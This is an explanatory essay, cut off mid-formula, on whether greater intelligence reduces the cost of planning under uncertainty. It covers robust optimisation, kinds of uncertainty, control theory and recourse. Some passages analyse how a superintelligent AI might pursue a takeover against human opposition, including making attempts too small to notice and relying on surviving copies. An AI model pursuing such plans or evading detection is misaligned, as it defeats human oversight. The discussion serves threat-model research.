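# Whether Greater Intelligence Reduces the Cost of Planning for Uncertainty

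## What the robustness penalty is and why its future is disputed

Planning under uncertainty means choosing what to do before knowing everything that will affect the outcome. Operations researchers, control engineers and economists all have theories of it, and in all of them protection against being wrong uses extra resources. A health service that stocks vaccine for a bad winter throws doses away after a mild one. An aircraft that carries spare fuel for a diversion burns more fuel because of the extra weight. Writers on advanced AI disagree about what would happen to this penalty if planners became far more intelligent than people. Some expect it to shrink to nothing, because such a planner would rarely be wrong and would correct itself quickly when it was. Others expect part of it to remain for any planner, because nobody can fully predict how people will behave.

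### Plans, models and the penalty

A planner is any agent, human or machine, that chooses its actions using a model, which is a description of the world that lets it predict the result of each action. The nominal plan is the one that would be best if the planner's best-guess model were exactly true. This plan can fail outright when the guess is inaccurate. *A unified approach to inverse robust optimization problems* (2021) points out that a solution computed for one fixed scenario may violate the problem's requirements in another. A robust plan performs acceptably in every situation the planner considers possible, and the set of those situations is called the uncertainty set.

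The standard mathematical version comes from robust optimisation, a branch of operations research that *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) traces to work by Soyster in 1973. The planner finds the worst result each plan could produce across all situations in the uncertainty set, then picks the plan whose worst result is least bad, without using probabilities. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) calls this model of uncertainty "deterministic and set-based", meaning that a situation either belongs to the set or does not.

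The robustness penalty is the performance a planner gives up, compared with one that knows the true situation, to do acceptably if its model is wrong. It equals the average performance of a planner that learns the situation first and then chooses the best plan for it, minus the average performance of the robust plan, with both averages taken over all the situations that might arise.

### The reserve problem

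In an invented example, a planner must buy supplies before it knows how many units it will need. The need is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 120 units, each unit costs 1, and the planner must not fall short. A planner that knew the need in advance would buy exactly that amount and spend 100 on average. A planner that doesn't know must buy 120. The robustness penalty is the difference between these average costs, which is 20, though the waste in any single year could be anything from 0 to 40.

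The range is 40 wide, and the penalty is half of that because the safe purchase is at the top of the range and the average need is in the middle. If better forecasting halves the range, to between 90 and 110, the safe purchase falls to 110 and the penalty also halves, to 10.

The nominal plan here is to buy 100 units, the planner's best guess. It saves 20 but runs out half the time. Buying 110 covers three-quarters of cases. Bertsimas and Sim, two operations researchers, introduced the name "price of robustness" for this kind of trade-off between the chance of breaking a requirement and the loss relative to the nominal plan. Their remedy is to remove the less likely scenarios from the uncertainty set. *A unified approach to inverse robust optimization problems* instead fixes the acceptable loss first, then looks for the most robust plan within that limit.

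Their baseline differs slightly from the one used for the robustness penalty. They measure from the nominal plan, while the penalty is measured from the plan of someone who knows the truth. In the reserve problem both baselines are 100, so the two measures agree, but they differ when the best guess is biased. If the planner's best guess were 90, the safe purchase would cost 30 more than the nominal plan, although the penalty would still be 20.

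The penalty also depends heavily on how the planner draws the uncertainty set. A planner who guards against anything from 60 to 140, when the true range is 80 to 120, incurs a penalty of 40 for no extra safety. One who guards only against 85 to 115 saves 5 but falls short one time in eight. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Na and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of the excess caution in practical applications to uncertainty sets that treat each constraint separately and ignore how the uncertainties are linked. Suppose one store supplies two towns, each needing 80 to 120 units. A planner who adds up the two worst cases buys 240. If the planner also knows that the towns never peak together and that their combined need never exceeds 210, it can buy 210 and still be safe. Better reasoning about facts the planner already has can therefore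 remove some of the penalty without any new observations.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The penalty is 20 whatever causes the range from 80 to 120, but the cause strongly affects whether the range can shrink. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) make a similar observation about learning systems: the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent who must decide at once, but it becomes relevant when the agent can delay the decision or act to find out more.

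Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data or better reasoning could remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of the Swahili word "kichwa", which someone who speaks no Swahili might think equally likely to mean "head" or "tail" until they check a dictionary. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that remains for a given observer however well they understand the process. Someone about to toss a fair coin also faces even odds of heads or tails, but the best possible model of the toss would give them only those odds.

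Strategic uncertainty is uncertainty about what another agent will choose, when that choice depends on what the agent expects the planner to do. Suppose a convoy can take the north road or the south road, and an ambusher can wait on only one of them. The ambusher wants to choose the same road as the convoy, so the convoy's planner cannot forecast the ambusher's choice without considering what the ambusher expects the convoy to do. The ambusher can also exploit any habit the planner adopts. Economists distinguish this from uncertainty about events such as the weather, which do not depend on what anyone expects.

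Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric depends on the observer. *How does a coin toss?* (George, 2019) sets out the simple mechanics of a tossed coin that does not bounce. If the coin leaves the hand at upward speed *u* and spins at *f* turns per second, it returns to its starting height after 2*u*/*g* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and makes 2*uf*/*g* turns in that time. At 2.5 metres per second and 20 turns per second, it makes about 10.2 turns and lands with its starting face up. At 20.6 turns per second, it makes about 10.5 turns and shows the other face. A person tossing a coin by hand cannot control the result because a three per cent difference in spin reverses it.

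According to Texas Public Radio's *the not so random coin toss* (2004), the statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a mechanical coin flipper, and found that a coin launched in exactly the same way lands in exactly the same way. He and his colleagues later studied human tosses with high-speed cameras. An observer who could use such a camera to measure the coin's speed and spin just after launch, and calculate the result in time, could predict the face before the coin landed. The uncertainty is epistemic for that observer, but it remains aleatoric for someone watching with the naked eye and for anyone who has to bet before the coin leaves the hand. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the coin to argue that the distinction has a clear meaning only within a particular model of the problem. Hüllermeier and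 Waegeman agree, and give a machine learning example in which two classes of object overlap when the learner records one feature of each but separate cleanly when it records two.

The examples do not show that enough intelligence would turn all aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that the word "aleatoric" covers both uncertainty that is irreducible in practice relative to a chosen model and uncertainty that the underlying theory makes irreducible. A better-equipped observer can remove the first kind. The coin example shows that some apparent randomness is of this first kind, but it does not show how much of the uncertainty in human affairs is.

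Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that epistemic uncertainty's common definition, as the part of uncertainty that shrinks with more data, conflicts with the standard way of measuring it. His construction has two regions and a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every observation in region A is a fair coin flip independent of the hidden bit, while an observation in region B reveals the bit exactly. A learner who must predict the result in region B but collects data only from region A is as uncertain after a million observations as after none, even though a single observation in region B would remove all of the uncertainty.

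In a noisy version, where a small share of the data comes from region B, the learner needs on the order of one divided by that share observations before its uncertainty falls much. Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data removes from epistemic uncertainty that only a different kind of observation removes. A relief agency with thirty years of records from calm years faces the second kind when it tries to estimate the need after an earthquake. Cleverer analysis of those records may not help, but visiting a region that has had an earthquake might. Greater intelligence reduces this kind of uncertainty only if the planner can also make the observations it lacks.

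### The two arguments

The case for escape from the penalty runs as follows.

1. The penalty comes from model error. A planner whose model was right would need no safety margin.
2. Intelligence reduces model error.
3. Replanning, which means revising a plan as observations arrive, corrects the error that remains. Control theorists call the general mechanism feedback.
4. The penalty therefore tends to zero as the planner's intelligence grows.

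The case against starts from where the uncertainty comes from.

1. Part of a planner's uncertainty comes from chaotic processes, in which tiny errors of measurement grow until they swamp the forecast; from opponents; and from people who change their behaviour in reaction to a prediction or a plan.
2. No model removes that part.
3. A floor therefore remains, a level below which the penalty does not fall however intelligent the planner becomes.

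The first two steps towards escape hold up well in one problem from control theory. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems* (Zheng, Furieri and colleagues, 2020) studies a system with linear dynamics that random noise disturbs and that the controller sees only through noisy measurements. The controller does not know the dynamics and has to estimate them from recorded data. It can then act as if the estimated model were true, which is called certainty equivalence, or it can be robust and guard against every model within some distance of the estimate. For systems that are stable without control, and for small enough model errors, the paper proves that the robust controller's extra cost grows at most in proportion to the error, so a tenfold improvement in the model cuts the bound on the extra cost tenfold. With certainty equivalence the extra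 cost grows only with the square of the error, so it shrinks faster as the model improves, but the method does not guarantee that the system stays stable, and it may fail when data are scarce.

In both cases the extra cost goes to zero as the model improves. However, this extra cost is measured against a controller that knows the true dynamics but not the future noise. Noise adds to the cost of both controllers, so its effect drops out of the difference. In the reserve problem, the comparison is with a planner who knows the actual need, so the full cost of not knowing it remains in the difference. The claim that a planner with the right model needs no margin is therefore ambiguous. A model that gives a fair coin even odds is exactly right, but a planner who uses it still does not know which face will come up. If "model error" means error about the odds, a perfect model can leave a penalty.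 If it means any failure to foresee the outcome, the penalty vanishes with model error, but it is much less obvious that intelligence could eliminate that error.

The case for a floor also has a gap. Its first two steps concern uncertainty, but its conclusion concerns cost, and uncertainty does not always lead to cost. A driver cannot predict the gusts on a bridge but loses almost nothing, because small steering corrections take little effort and come in time. In the reserve problem, the planner pays for everything it cannot foresee only because the rules make it buy in advance and forbid late purchases. A floor under the penalty therefore also requires that some corrections come too late or cost too much.

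The two arguments can also both be right, each about a different part of the penalty. Suppose the need in the reserve problem is a base level between 85 and 115, which research could establish, plus or minus up to 5 units for accidents that nobody can foresee. The need still ranges from 80 to 120. If high and low values are equally likely in both parts, the average need is still 100 and the penalty still 20. A planner who learns the base level buys 5 units more than that, and the penalty drops to 5. While the penalty is falling from 20 towards 5, the record fits the escape argument, and the trend cannot show whether there is a floor further down.

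### Why it matters for AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists "strategizing", the ability to make long-term plans for distant goals, among the cognitive superpowers that an AI system might develop, which suggests that greater intelligence might escape the penalty. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, reply that intelligence has diminishing returns in such planning because it involves long horizons and many hard-to-predict agents. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues from chaos theory that some predictions, probably including some about human behaviour, are impossible for any intelligence.

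The exchange bears on whether a much more capable AI system could carry out a plan that people were trying to stop. If the penalty tends to zero, such a system could commit to a long chain of steps with little slack. If a substantial penalty remains, the system would need spare resources, fallback plans and time to see how each step had gone, which would make the attempt more demanding and perhaps easier to notice. The research group AI Impacts discusses the issue in terms of "headroom", the gap between human ability at a task and the best ability possible. If the skills that decide a contest have little headroom, people might not be at much of a disadvantage, perhaps with help from AI systems built for narrow tasks, but if there is a lot, they would be at a serious one.

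AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts that chaos lowers the ceiling on some skills, but doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people with such help could hold their own against a superintelligent system. On this reading, their argument implies that the gap in skill is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero. The size of the floor also matters, since a planner with a budget of 1,000 in the reserve problem can absorb a penalty of 20 every time with little effect. People who resist a plan are also planners, with a penalty of their own. The outcome of a contest depends partly on the difference between the two penalties, and a floor under the AI system's penalty limits how large an advantage it can gain from that difference.

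## How better world models reduce the penalty

The second step of the escape argument is that intelligence reduces model error. The evidence for this is strongest when a planner can run many trials on a system that stays the same, because control theorists can then calculate how much a given amount of data improves performance. Their results support the escape argument by showing that, once its model is good enough, a planner does better by trusting the model completely than by guarding against its errors.

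### The linear quadratic regulator

Most of these results concern the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. A system has a state *x*, which is a list of numbers such as the position and speed of each part of a machine. At every step the planner observes the state and chooses an input *u*, such as the force from each motor. The next state is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ + *Bu*ₜ + *w*ₜ

where the matrix *A* describes how the state develops by itself, *B* describes what the inputs do to it, and *w* is a random disturbance. The planner wants to hold the state near zero without too much effort, so it minimises the long-run average of *x*ᵀ*Qx* + *u*ᵀ*Ru*. The matrices *Q* and *R* set the price of deviation and of effort. Both terms are quadratic, so a deviation twice as large costs four times as much. A planner who knows *A* and *B* can calculate the best policy exactly, and it takes the simple form *u* = *Kx*,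 with a fixed matrix *K*.

*On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) studies a planner who must estimate *A* and *B* from experiments. The method fits a model to the data and calculates a bound, ε, on how far the model could be from the truth. It then designs a controller that is robust against every system within that distance, so ε sets the size of the uncertainty set. The paper proves that, given enough data, the robust controller's cost exceeds that of a controller that knows *A* and *B* by an amount that grows at most in proportion to ε.

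In simulations, certainty equivalence, which treats the estimated model as exact, often made the system unstable, so that deviations grew over time, even when the planner had plenty of data. The robust method, which allows for errors in the model, stabilised the same system after few observations.

When ε is small, certainty equivalence adds little cost. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the excess cost then grows at most in proportion to ε². A hypothetical system with one state variable shows why the error is squared. Let the next state be *ax* + *u* + *w*, and let the cost be the average squared deviation of the state from zero, with effort ignored. A planner who knows *a* sets *u* = −*ax*, leaving only the new disturbance, so the cost equals the variance of *w*, say 1. If the planner's estimate of *a* is off by ε,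 a fraction ε of each deviation carries over into the next step, and the cost becomes 1/(1 − ε²). An error of 0.1 raises the cost by about 1 per cent, and an error of 0.01 raises it by about 0.01 per cent.

The cost curve is flat near the best policy, so a small departure from that policy hardly raises the cost. But an error of 0.5 raises the cost by a third, and with an error of 1 or more the deviations grow without limit.

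### What more data buys

Mania and colleagues note that ε generally falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, *N*. A hundred times as much data therefore cuts ε tenfold. This lowers the bound on the robust controller's excess cost tenfold and the bound for certainty equivalence a hundredfold. If both bounds start at 10 per cent, the robust bound falls to 1 per cent and the certainty equivalence bound to 0.1 per cent. The robust method would need 10,000 times the original data for its bound to reach 0.1 per cent.

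These figures are guarantees, and a robust controller may do better than its guarantee. But Dean and colleagues saw the same reversal in simulations, where certainty equivalence performed better once the estimation error was small. They also tried a robust method that guards only against instability, and it did well at small errors too. Mania and colleagues' explanation is that when ε is small enough, the best controller for the fitted model already stabilizes every system in the uncertainty set, so the robustness requirement no longer rules anything out and the method selects what is in effect the certainty-equivalent controller.

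A planner with a good enough model can stop taking extra precautions without relaxing its safety requirement. As the model improves, the uncertainty set shrinks until the nominal plan meets the requirement, and from then on the requirement imposes no penalty.

A planner that stops allowing for uncertainty too soon can lose control of the system, and the guarantee for certainty equivalence holds only when ε is much smaller than the robust guarantee requires. Part of the difference comes from a number, always at least 1, that measures how strongly the system and its best controller amplify signals. The certainty equivalence bound contains the fifteenth power of this number, while the robust bound, put into comparable terms, contains its square. If the number is 2, those factors are 32,768 and 4. Mania and colleagues say they could have tightened their bound by using a longer formula, so the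 gap in practice is probably smaller. They still conclude that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate.

### When the guarantees apply

All of this assumes that *A* and *B* stay fixed while the planner learns and acts. *Certainty Equivalent Quadratic Control for Markov Jump Systems* (Du, Sattar and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the assumption somewhat by letting the system switch at random between several modes, each with its own *A* and *B*, as a relief service might alternate between calm and stormy seasons. If ε bounds the error in the dynamics and η the error in the switching probabilities, the excess cost of certainty equivalence grows at most in proportion to (ε + η)². This result still assumes that the switching probabilities never change and that the planner can always see which mode is active. An opponent who changes tactics in response to the planner may violate both conditions.

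The planner also knows in advance that the dynamics are linear and only has to estimate the parameters. If the true system is nonlinear, more data will bring the model closer to the best linear fit but won't close the gap between that fit and the true system. Greater intelligence may help most in finding the right form for the model, since a planner who has it can make good use of data that would mislead a planner who doesn't.

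Finally, the data have to be informative about every part of the system that matters. In the experiments that Dean and colleagues analysed, the planner feeds random inputs into the system and watches what happens. Their bound on the error in *A* depends on the part of the state that inputs and disturbances move least, because the planner sees too little movement there to learn from. Doubling the size of the inputs halves their bound on the error in *B*, as would running four times as many experiments. Larger inputs therefore let the planner learn faster, but they are not always acceptable.

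### Plans that press against their limits

When the best plan runs up against a hard limit, small departures from it are no longer nearly harmless. *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Tu and colleagues, 2019) requires both the state and the inputs to stay within fixed bounds, whatever the disturbances, so a planner with an imperfect model must leave a margin inside them. A good enough model removes the penalty for this margin if the ideal plan already leaves that much room, but if the ideal plan goes right up to a bound, any model error carries some penalty.

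In one simulation, a planner controlled an object's position and speed by changing only its speed. The planner found safe plans even with a model error of 0.1, and a smaller error let the object run closer to its bounds. The guarantee on how much performance a plan could lose came from comparing the ideal plan with a stricter one, which also used the true dynamics but kept extra distance from the bounds. With an error of 0.05 or more, no plan met the stricter bounds, so the guarantee did not apply. With an error of 0.03 or less, the stricter plan performed almost as well as the ideal one.

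In the reserve problem, where shortages are not allowed, a planner who knew the need would buy exactly that amount. If the planner can forecast the need only to within *e* units either way, the penalty is *e*. A hundred times as much data might cut *e* from 20 to 2, which would reduce the penalty tenfold. If shortages were allowed, and a shortage or surplus of *k* units carried a penalty of *k*², the planner would buy its best guess. With every need in the range equally likely, the average penalty would be *e*²/3, and the same data would cut it from about 133 to about 1.3. Better forecasting therefore reduces the penalty by a larger factor when small errors carry small penalties than when any shortfall is a failure.

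### Systems that are hard to learn

The square-root rule describes how the error shrinks as samples accumulate, but the number of samples a planner needs to get started varies enormously. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (Tsiamis and Pappas, 2021) proved that for some classes of linear system this number grows at least exponentially with the number of state variables, whatever method the learner uses to estimate the dynamics. Because a planner does not always need the whole model, this left open whether such systems are also hard to control. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that even learning to keep a system stable can take exponentially many samples.

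The trouble arises in systems with fewer inputs than state variables, where the planner must influence some variables indirectly. Tsiamis and colleagues give an example with two variables. The planner can push only the second, which affects the first with strength α. To steady the first variable, the planner must know whether α is positive or negative, because a push in the wrong direction makes it less steady. With pushes and disturbances of about size 1, finding the sign takes on the order of 1/α² samples, which is about a hundred if α is 0.1 and about a million if α is 0.001. If α can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is always enough.

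A signal weakens with each link in a chain of influence. If each variable passes on half of what it receives, the signal falls to about a thousandth of its original strength after ten links, and the planner needs about a million samples to distinguish it from noise as large as the original signal. After twenty links, the planner needs about a trillion.

These lower bounds come from information theory and cover every possible algorithm, so a more intelligent learner cannot get around them by analysing the same data better. However, they apply to the hardest systems in a class and to planners with limited input energy. Tsiamis and colleagues also proved that, as long as no link is too weak, the difficulty of learning grows at most exponentially with the number of steps an input needs to reach every part of the state. Where inputs reach every part quickly, learning is easy even in a large system.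 A planner facing a long chain can look for a way to act on the distant variables directly, or learn the strength of the links from another source. Trying to change a government's policy through public opinion involves this sort of chain, but the theorem does not cover it because people are not linear systems.

### What reasoning can extract from data

Greater intelligence could still reduce the penalty greatly if existing learners waste most of the information in their data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about superintelligent AI, made this case in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. In the story, the people of Earth work together to decode a signal from space that arrives at one bit per second. Within five hours they notice that it roughly repeats from the 16,385th bit. When they split it into groups of 32 bits, they find that the first group differs from the second by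 only seven bits and from the 513th by only six. They guess that the signal is a picture 512 groups wide, and then notice an asymmetry that an ordinary picture would not have.

Yudkowsky argues that Einstein used evidence better than other physicists but far less well than is possible. He claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would have thought of general relativity "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

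The blogger titotal took up this claim in a reply. Three equally spaced frames give three heights, from which an observer can calculate one value for the apple's acceleration. Any three heights fit some constant acceleration exactly, so the observer cannot test whether the acceleration is constant. Nor can the observer distinguish Newton's theory from Einstein's, because the two differ by at most about one part in a billion for an apple falling on Earth. Einstein drew on much else that he knew to develop general relativity, including the theory of electromagnetism and the constancy of the speed of light.

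Yudkowsky's qualification partly answers this objection, since he claimed only that the reasoner would have the theory under consideration. But a robust plan has to withstand every hypothesis that the data leave open. Observations shrink this uncertainty set by ruling hypotheses out. Thinking of another hypothesis does not shrink the set and may enlarge it.

Data can also contain more than people expect. In the 1500s, people might reasonably have concluded that nobody could learn what the Sun is made of without going there, but astronomers later worked it out from sunlight, because the Sun's composition affects the light it gives off. By contrast, a film of a falling rock would look the same on many inhabited planets, so even a perfect reasoner could learn little from it about the psychology of whoever made it. Better reasoning can recover a fact from data only if the data would have been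 different had the fact been different.

Large bodies of data often fail this test when the planner needs to predict the effects of an intervention. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that a learner can know exactly how often two things occur together without knowing which causes the other. An agency might find that towns with larger warehouses also use more supplies. Perhaps the warehouses encourage people to use more, or perhaps officials built them where use was already high. Without further assumptions, both explanations can fit the records equally well, however many towns they cover. If the agency built warehouses in randomly chosen towns, it could soon tell which explanation was right. Like the learner in Young's construction, who needs an observation from region B, the agency needs a different kind of data. A more intelligent planner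 would probably see sooner which experiment to run, but it would still have to run it.

### Acting to learn and acting to succeed

Around 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum studied planners whose actions both steer a system and reveal how it works, and he called their problem dual control. The two purposes conflict because the small corrections that keep a system near its target reveal little about it, and learning more requires disturbing the system, which moves it away from the target. In the example with the unknown sign, a cautious planner would avoid pushing because a push might do harm, and so would never find out which way to push.

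When a task is long enough, the loss per step from experimenting becomes negligible. Suppose a planner in an LQR problem adds random probing of variance *s*² to its inputs for *T* steps. The probing adds a total loss of about *Ts*² and reduces the model error to about 1/(*s*√*T*). With certainty equivalence, the loss per step from model error is about the square of that error, or 1/*s*² in total over the *T* steps. The combined loss is smallest, at about √*T*, when *s*² is about 1/√*T*. The robust controller's guarantee is proportional to the error, so the same calculation gives a total of about *T* to the power two-thirds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over a million steps the planner loses about 1,000 units with certainty equivalence, or a thousandth of a unit per step, and about 10,000 with the robust guarantee.

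Hard limits make the conflict worse. In the constrained problem, Dean and colleagues describe exploration and safety as "fundamentally at odds". Their planner adds small random inputs to a controller that keeps the system within its bounds. Tighter bounds leave less room for this probing, but a better model lets the planner probe more without losing safety. They also note that a planner with no initial knowledge of the dynamics cannot guarantee safety, so it needs a rough model before it can safely run the experiments that would give it a good one.

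The value of an experiment also depends on how often the planner can use the result. In one version of the reserve problem, the need is a base level between 85 and 115 units, plus or minus up to 5 for accidents. A survey that reveals the base level lets the planner buy 105 units on average instead of 120, a saving of 15. If the survey costs as much as 40 units, it is worth commissioning only if the planner will buy at least three times for the same base level. If the base level changes every year, the survey never pays for itself.

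People may also notice an experiment and change their behavior because of it. Suppose a survey costs 10, but news of it makes people hoard and adds 10 units to the need. The planner then buys 115 units on average and pays 10 for the survey, for a total of 125. Without the survey, it would have spent 120.

The conflict is greatest when a plan depends on how people would respond to something that has never happened to them. Records of their behaviour come from other situations, and the only direct way to observe the response is to provoke it. A small trial may reveal the plan, or it may not produce the response, since people can tolerate a minor imposition and resist a major one. Some acts also allow only one attempt. A general cannot rehearse a surprise attack on the enemy he means to surprise, and the √*T* calculation does not help him because *T* is 1.

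People who worry about advanced AI often argue that humanity would get only one chance to make a superintelligent system safe, because a failure might be permanent. A system that tried to take power against people's wishes could also have only one chance. If people responded to a failed attempt by shutting it down or retraining it, the system could not use what it had learned. It would have to infer beforehand, from earlier and milder events, how governments, companies and the public would react to an unprecedented one.

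The system could reduce the problem in several ways. It might study how institutions handled past emergencies, or make attempts so small that nobody recognised them. It might also practise on simulated people, but they would behave as its model predicts, so practice could reveal flaws in the plan but not errors in the model. The system might also have an advantage over the people opposing it if one failure did not stop it, for example because other copies were still running.

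*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different question, but a remark in it gives this reasoning some formal support. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent would already need an accurate model of its environment if it had to achieve a range of goals without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure would kill it. Their theorem shows how accurate that model must be, at least for simple environments.

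### World models inside AI agents

A planner might hope to avoid the problem of learning a model by learning good behaviour directly, as many AI systems do. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent cannot do this if it is to be generally competent. Their environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and any of which it can eventually reach from any other. Each action leads from one state to the next with a fixed probability, *P*. The agent receives goals made up of as many as *n* subgoals, which it must achieve in order. It has a failure rate δ if its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem states that anyone who can see which action the agent would choose for each goal can work out every transition probability in the environment, with an error of at most

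√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals when it cannot achieve both, and its choices show which goal is more likely to succeed. One could find a gambler's estimate of a loaded coin's bias in much the same way, by asking whether they would rather bet on more or fewer than 40 heads in 100 tosses, then 41, and so on until they switched sides. This method doesn't require looking inside the agent or knowing how its developers trained it.

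If a transition has an even chance of happening and the agent performs optimally, the error is at most 0.1 when *n* is 51 and at most 0.01 when *n* is 5,001. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have more accurate models. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not have a model. They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the first theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model, and its average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

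The theorem supports the escape argument in one respect, since it links greater competence to smaller model error. But it allows large relative errors in the probabilities of rare events, which are often the reason planners keep reserves. For a transition with a probability of 0.001 and an *n* of 51, the permitted error is about 0.006, six times the probability. An agent can therefore be very competent overall while knowing almost nothing about how likely a rare event is.

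Richens and colleagues also conclude that anything that makes the world hard to model limits an agent, because its competence depends on its model. They list complexity, unpredictability, limited data and hidden common causes among the obstacles. An agent that cannot learn a good enough model beforehand has to learn while acting. The speed at which it can interact with the world then limits how fast it learns, and thinking faster does not shorten the wait for a harvest or an election.

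The earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt concerns agents that must cope with changes in their environment, which is closer to what a robust plan requires. They proved that an agent which performs well under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which captures what would happen under interventions as well as what usually happens together. As the agent approaches the best possible performance, the model approaches the truth. Conversely, a causal model with a small error is enough to find policies whose loss is at most proportional to that error. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions immediately, without experimenting on the patients, the doctor has to understand how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

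The agent in their theorem knows which change has occurred, which a planner often does not. Coping with unidentified changes is at least as hard, so the theorem sets a minimum for what a robust agent must know. The proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, such as diagnosis or forecasting. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites an extension to tasks where the agent's actions do change the environment, as most plans do. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) seeks further theorems that infer what an agent must have learned from how well it makes decisions under uncertainty.

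Good predictions alone are limited evidence of a good world model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) devised a test for foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. They repeatedly adapt a model to small artificial datasets that obey a known law, then examine how it extends the pattern to new cases. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics from the orbits of planets should tend to extend new data in ways that respect Newton's laws. They found that a model could predict orbits well without having learned the law that produces them.

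This does not contradict the theorems, which apply to agents that succeed across a wide range of goals or changed conditions. Predicting familiar cases well does not meet that standard. Certainty equivalence is safe only when the model error is small in the conditions where the plan will operate, so a planner that estimates this error from its record on familiar cases may switch to the nominal plan too early.

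## What replanning can and cannot replace

The third step of the escape argument is that replanning corrects any error that remains after learning. In the reserve problem, replanning could not correct any error because the planner had to buy every unit in advance. If the planner can also buy later, the penalty depends on the price of buying late as well as the quality of the forecast.

### The price of a late correction

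Suppose the planner can buy extra units once it knows the need, at a price of *c* each, where *c* is at least 1. Operations researchers call this kind of later correction recourse. The planner still never falls short, but it no longer has to cover the worst case in advance.

To find the best advance purchase, consider one more unit. It costs 1 now. If the planner leaves it out, it pays *c* for the unit later, but only if the need turns out to be that high. The planner should therefore keep buying in advance for as long as the chance of needing the next unit is above 1/*c*. Once it has *Q* units, and with every need from 80 to 120 equally likely, that chance is (120 − *Q*)/40. Setting this equal to 1/*c* gives

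*Q* = 120 − 40/*c*

The planner then has to buy late in a share 1/*c* of cases. The shortfall in those cases lies anywhere from 0 to 40/*c* units and averages 20/*c*. Over all cases, late purchases average 20/*c*² units and cost 20/*c*. Adding the advance purchase brings the average total to 120 − 20/*c*. A planner that knew the need would spend 100 on average, so

penalty = 20 × (1 − 1/*c*)

| Price of a late unit | Best advance purchase | Chance of buying late | Average cost | Penalty |
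|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | certain | 100 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 93.3 | 67% | 106.7 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 106.7 | 33% | 113.3 | 13.3 |
| no late purchases | 120 | none | 120 | 20 |

When late units cost no more than early ones, the planner buys the 80 units it is sure to need and waits to buy the rest. Its forecast is as poor as before, but the penalty is zero. Even when late units cost three times as much, the option to buy later removes a third of the penalty.

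If a planner can forecast the need to within *e* units either way, recourse reduces the penalty from *e* to *e* × (1 − 1/*c*), where *c* is the late price. The remaining uncertainty is multiplied by a factor that ranges from 0, when correcting late costs nothing extra, to 1, when correction is impossible. A worse forecaster can therefore have a smaller penalty if its late price is lower. A planner with an error of 20 units and a late price of 1.1 has a penalty of 1.8, while one with an error of 5 units and a late price of 3 has a penalty of 3.3.

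This calculation is for a planner that minimises average cost. A planner that minimised its highest possible cost would still buy 120 units whenever *c* is above 1, because relying on late units makes the worst case more expensive. A third planner might minimise its greatest regret, the most it could overspend compared with someone who knew the need. It would buy 120 − 40/*c* units, the same as the average-cost planner, and overspend by at most 40 × (1 − 1/*c*). Recourse can therefore be valuable even without probabilities, but its value depends on what the planner is trying to minimise.

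A more intelligent planner might also reduce the factor for correction. If it finds a buyer who takes surplus units at half price, the penalty at *c* = 3 falls from 13.3 to 8. Or it might pay a supplier 0.25 per unit for the right to buy 40 more units at the ordinary price. It would then buy 80 units outright, and the penalty would be the 10 it spends on the reservation. The supplier would have to keep the stock, so part of the cost would move to the supplier, and the fee would have to cover it.

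### Forecasts that keep arriving

Most planners can revise a plan many times as their information improves. *Valuing predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017) describes the head of a relief organisation who learns on a Sunday that a hurricane will probably reach the US East Coast on Friday. The forecast is accurate about where the storm will be on Monday but much less so about where it will come ashore. She makes a provisional plan, knowing that a better forecast will arrive the next day and that changing the plan will cost money.

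The two economists wanted to know how much such a planner gains from seeing far ahead. In the version of the model that Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, set out, the planner chooses a number *X* in every period, such as the level of a tax or a stock of protective equipment. The best choice for the period is θ, which the planner learns only afterwards. Its loss in period *n* is

½(*X*ₙ₊₁ − θₙ)² + ½α(*X*ₙ₊₁ − *X*ₙ)²

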